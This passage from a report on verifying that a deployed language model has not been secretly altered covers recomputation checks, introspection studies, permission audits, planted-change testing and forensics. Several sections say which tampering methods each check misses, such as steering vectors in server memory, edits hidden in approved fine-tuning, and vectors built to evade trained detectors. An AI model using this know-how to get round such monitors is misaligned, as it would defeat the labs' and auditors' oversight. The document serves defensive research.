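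Their own main method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of words instead. To choose a token, the serving software typically adds a random number gᵢ, scaled by the temperature T, to the model's score ℓᵢ for each token and takes the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ

A recorded seed determines the random numbers, so a verifier can reproduce them. Suppose T is 1, the scores are 2.0 for "yes" and 1.5 for "no", and the seed gives 0.1 and 0.4. The totals are 2.1 and 1.9, so the model should write "yes". If a steering vector raises the score of "no" by 0.5, its total becomes 2.4 and the server writes "no". In the verifier's clean copy, "yes" still has the higher total, by 2.1 − 1.9 = 0.2. The method averages these gaps over many tokens.

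Honest servers match the verifier on over 98% of tokens. With false alarms limited to 1%, Token-DiFR detected a model with weights rounded to four bits at an AUROC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. A milder change, which rounded only the stored intermediate results, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The smallest changes were sometimes undetectable when the honest runs came from several types of chip, because differences between the chips hid them, but a few thousand tokens were enough when the hardware matched. A second version, which compares compressed activations, detected the four-bit model in two tokens but has the same loophole as TOPLOC.

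These figures are for rounding, wrong seeds and faults in choosing tokens, so they don't give a detection rate for steering. A steering vector strong enough to change many answers should be fairly easy to catch. A weak one, or one that the operator applies to few conversations, could go undetected. If a vector affects one conversation in 1,000 and the lab rechecks 1,000 at random, the chance that it misses every affected one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

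A lab that checks 10,000 batches a day at a 1% false-alarm rate will get about 100 false alarms a day. Requiring a second alarm on a fresh batch from the same server would reduce that to about one, if the errors are independent.

When a check finds steering, an investigator who has the served model's activations at every layer can use them to find the vector. The investigator subtracts the activations of a clean copy run on the same text. The two sets agree before the steered layer, apart from rounding, and at that layer they differ by αv, the vector multiplied by its strength.

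### Who can run these checks

Recomputation requires the weights, so a lab can check its own service and an embedded evaluator could check it against a clean copy inside the lab, but a customer of a closed model can't. *From Models to Services* (2026) identifies one defence that customers can run alone, *model equality testing*, which compares a sample of the service's answers with a sample from the reference model. With about ten answers per prompt, it detected a range of distortions with a median power of 77.4%, so it typically missed a distortion more than a fifth of the time. Customers of a closed model can only compare today's answers with earlier ones, which would reveal a sudden change but not steering that was there from the start.

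A *zero-knowledge proof* would let a lab prove, without revealing the weights, that it ran the approved model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) puts the computing time at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for Llama 2-generation models, which is too slow for ordinary use.

The table is a synthesis comparing three checks a lab could run on its own service. Recomputation here means comparing against an approved copy, and it works only if the sample includes affected conversations and the effect is large enough to detect.

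| Unauthorised change | Checksum of weights | Checksum of code and configuration | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to the production weights | Catches it | Misses it | Can catch it |
| Steering vector in a settings file | Misses it | Catches it | Can catch it |
| Steering vector written into a server's memory | Misses it | Misses it | Can catch it |
| New system prompt | Misses it | Catches it | Can catch it, if the copy uses the approved prompt |
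| Edit hidden inside an approved fine-tuning run | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, because the approved copy contains the edit |

### Finding an edit inside an approved change

The last row of the table is the hardest case. If a lab has the checkpoint from before an isolated edit, it can find the edit by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. In the earlier toy example, this leaves 1.5 in one place and zeros everywhere else. A rank-one edit to a large matrix may change every number, but the difference still has the form ukᵀ, in which every row is a multiple of the same vector. Standard software can recognise this pattern, and ordinary fine-tuning of a full matrix would rarely produce it.

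An edit is harder to detect if the saboteur makes it during an approved fine-tuning run. Comparing the checkpoints from before and after the run then shows the edit mixed with millions of legitimate changes, and a small edit may not stand out. The auditor could instead repeat the approved run from its recorded data and seeds, then subtract the resulting weights from those of the saved checkpoint. Any difference is either rounding noise or a change that nobody approved. This method won't detect harmful behaviour that the saboteur put into the training data, because the repeated run will reproduce it, so the auditor still has to check the data.

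### Asking the model

An easier check is to ask the model whether somebody has altered its activations. Lindsey (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The prompt told the model that researchers might inject a "thought", and on some trials the researchers added a vector for a concept such as dust or poetry to its activations. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

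In those trials, Lindsey told the model what to look for. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the concept. Random vectors were also harder to notice, and the model detected them in nine of 100 trials even at a much higher strength.

Changing a model can make it much better at detecting tampering. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), removing the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A small trained addition to the model raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without increasing false alarms. Both results are for altered models, and a lab could not reasonably remove refusals from its product to make tampering easier to notice.

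It is also unclear what the models are detecting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Open models often reported these as injections. When Llama 3.1 70B could answer that the prompt had been changed, that the activations had been changed, or that neither had, it did little better than chance. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything odd. They also cite *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which tested 821 concepts on two very large open models and similarly suggests that a model can notice an anomaly without being able to identify the concept.

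*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters could report that their computation had changed. The models did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.5007, but a linear probe on the same activations could tell altered runs from unaltered ones with 75% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another. This gives labs a good reason to grant a monitor permission to observe activations instead of relying on the model's account.

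Training a model to report steering has its own drawbacks. The detectors that Fonseca Rivera trained worked on vectors that pointed roughly the same way as those in training, but they caught about 1% of vectors made by one standard alternative method and none of the random ones. A saboteur could therefore evade such a detector by building the vector differently. The training also cut Gemma 2 9B's score on a school arithmetic test from 82.8% to 13.0% and raised Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23% without any steering.

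### Testing the division

A lab can have good rules and good logs and still leave one account with too much power. For example, a permissions list may show that an auditor can only read activations, while the auditor's account also belongs to an old project group that can edit the serving configuration. The simplest test is for a reviewer to log in with a test account for each role and try the forbidden operations, including ones that look like reads, such as PyTorch commands that overwrite an array. The review should cover AI agents, automated programs, and anyone who can change permissions or the log.

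The second test is to match changes with approvals. The reviewer starts from the machines because the log may not include every change. If the digest of a server's configuration changed on Tuesday at 14:00, there should be one approval for that exact digest at that time. The reviewer then starts from the expired approvals and checks that somebody has reversed each change they covered. This would catch a steering trial that was due to end after an hour but is still running.

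The third test is to plant harmless unauthorised changes and count how many the lab catches. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a similar test for training data, which they call *canary testing*. Staff plant samples known to be malicious, and if these get through, somebody may have tampered with the filters. For changes to a model, a small team could add an unapproved vector to a settings file, swap a checkpoint for one with a tiny edit, or reuse an expired approval. Changes that affect answers belong on a copy that serves no customers but has the same monitoring as the live service. A vector with a strength of zero is safe anywhere, but it tests only the checks on configuration because it doesn't change the computation.

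The people who respond to alarms shouldn't know when a test is coming. But someone has to know, or a saboteur who gets caught could claim to be running one. The team can give an outside evaluator the digest of its plan beforehand and reveal the plan afterwards.

If the lab catches all 60 planted changes, its true miss rate could still be above zero. With a miss rate of p, the chance of catching all 60 is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

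p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049,

so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 5%. One miss in 60 would raise the bound to about 7.7%. To get it down to 1%, the lab would have to catch 299 out of 299.

This bound applies only to the kinds of changes the team planted. Sixty copies of the same vector amount to little more than one test. If the 60 are 20 vectors, 20 weight edits and 20 misused approvals, the bound for each kind is about 14%. A real attacker will also look for the change most likely to escape detection, so the team should plant changes that are hard to detect, such as weaker vectors and changes that affect a smaller share of traffic, and publish the results by type. These tests would also supply the missing detection rates for steering.

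### What investigators need afterwards

When a change gets through, someone has to work out what happened. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) divides an investigation into collecting evidence, preserving it, analysing it and reporting, and describes what investigators can do at each stage with each level of access. In this scheme, white-box investigators have the weights and training data, grey-box investigators have the logs and prompts, and black-box investigators see only inputs and outputs.

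Their example is a financial adviser's AI assistant that begins to push clients toward a fraudulent product. The adviser's firm can show from its logs that the documents the assistant consulted don't by themselves explain the behaviour. The company that supplied the model can link the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning data. A regulator who sees only the assistant's answers can show a harmful pattern but can't tell whether the model or its inputs caused it. The regulator then learns that the supplier has already updated the model.

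Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a *model version attestation* to prevent that last problem. This is a verifiable, timestamped link between an answer and the exact model, configuration and retrieved documents behind it. Log entries with digests for each of these would provide most of that link. The EU AI Act already requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and it requires their providers to keep the logs and report serious incidents, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that it doesn't define this kind of attestation.

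They also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. Activations in the processors' memory disappear first, often before the request has finished. The assembled prompt and network traffic come next, then the server's ordinary memory, logs, stored documents and agents' records. Weights and training data last longest, but usually only the developer has them.

An edit to the weights stays in a file that investigators can examine a year later, but a steering vector in a server's memory is lost when the server restarts. An engineer who responds to an emergency by reloading the last approved checkpoint may destroy the only copy of the vector. If a short delay is safe, the engineer should take the affected server out of service, leave it running, and restore the service on other machines.

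Dehghantanha and Homayoun haven't yet evaluated their framework on real investigations. A lab could test it by planting a change and giving investigators only the harmful answers and the retained records. The investigators would then try to identify the vector, the account that added it and the conversations it affected.
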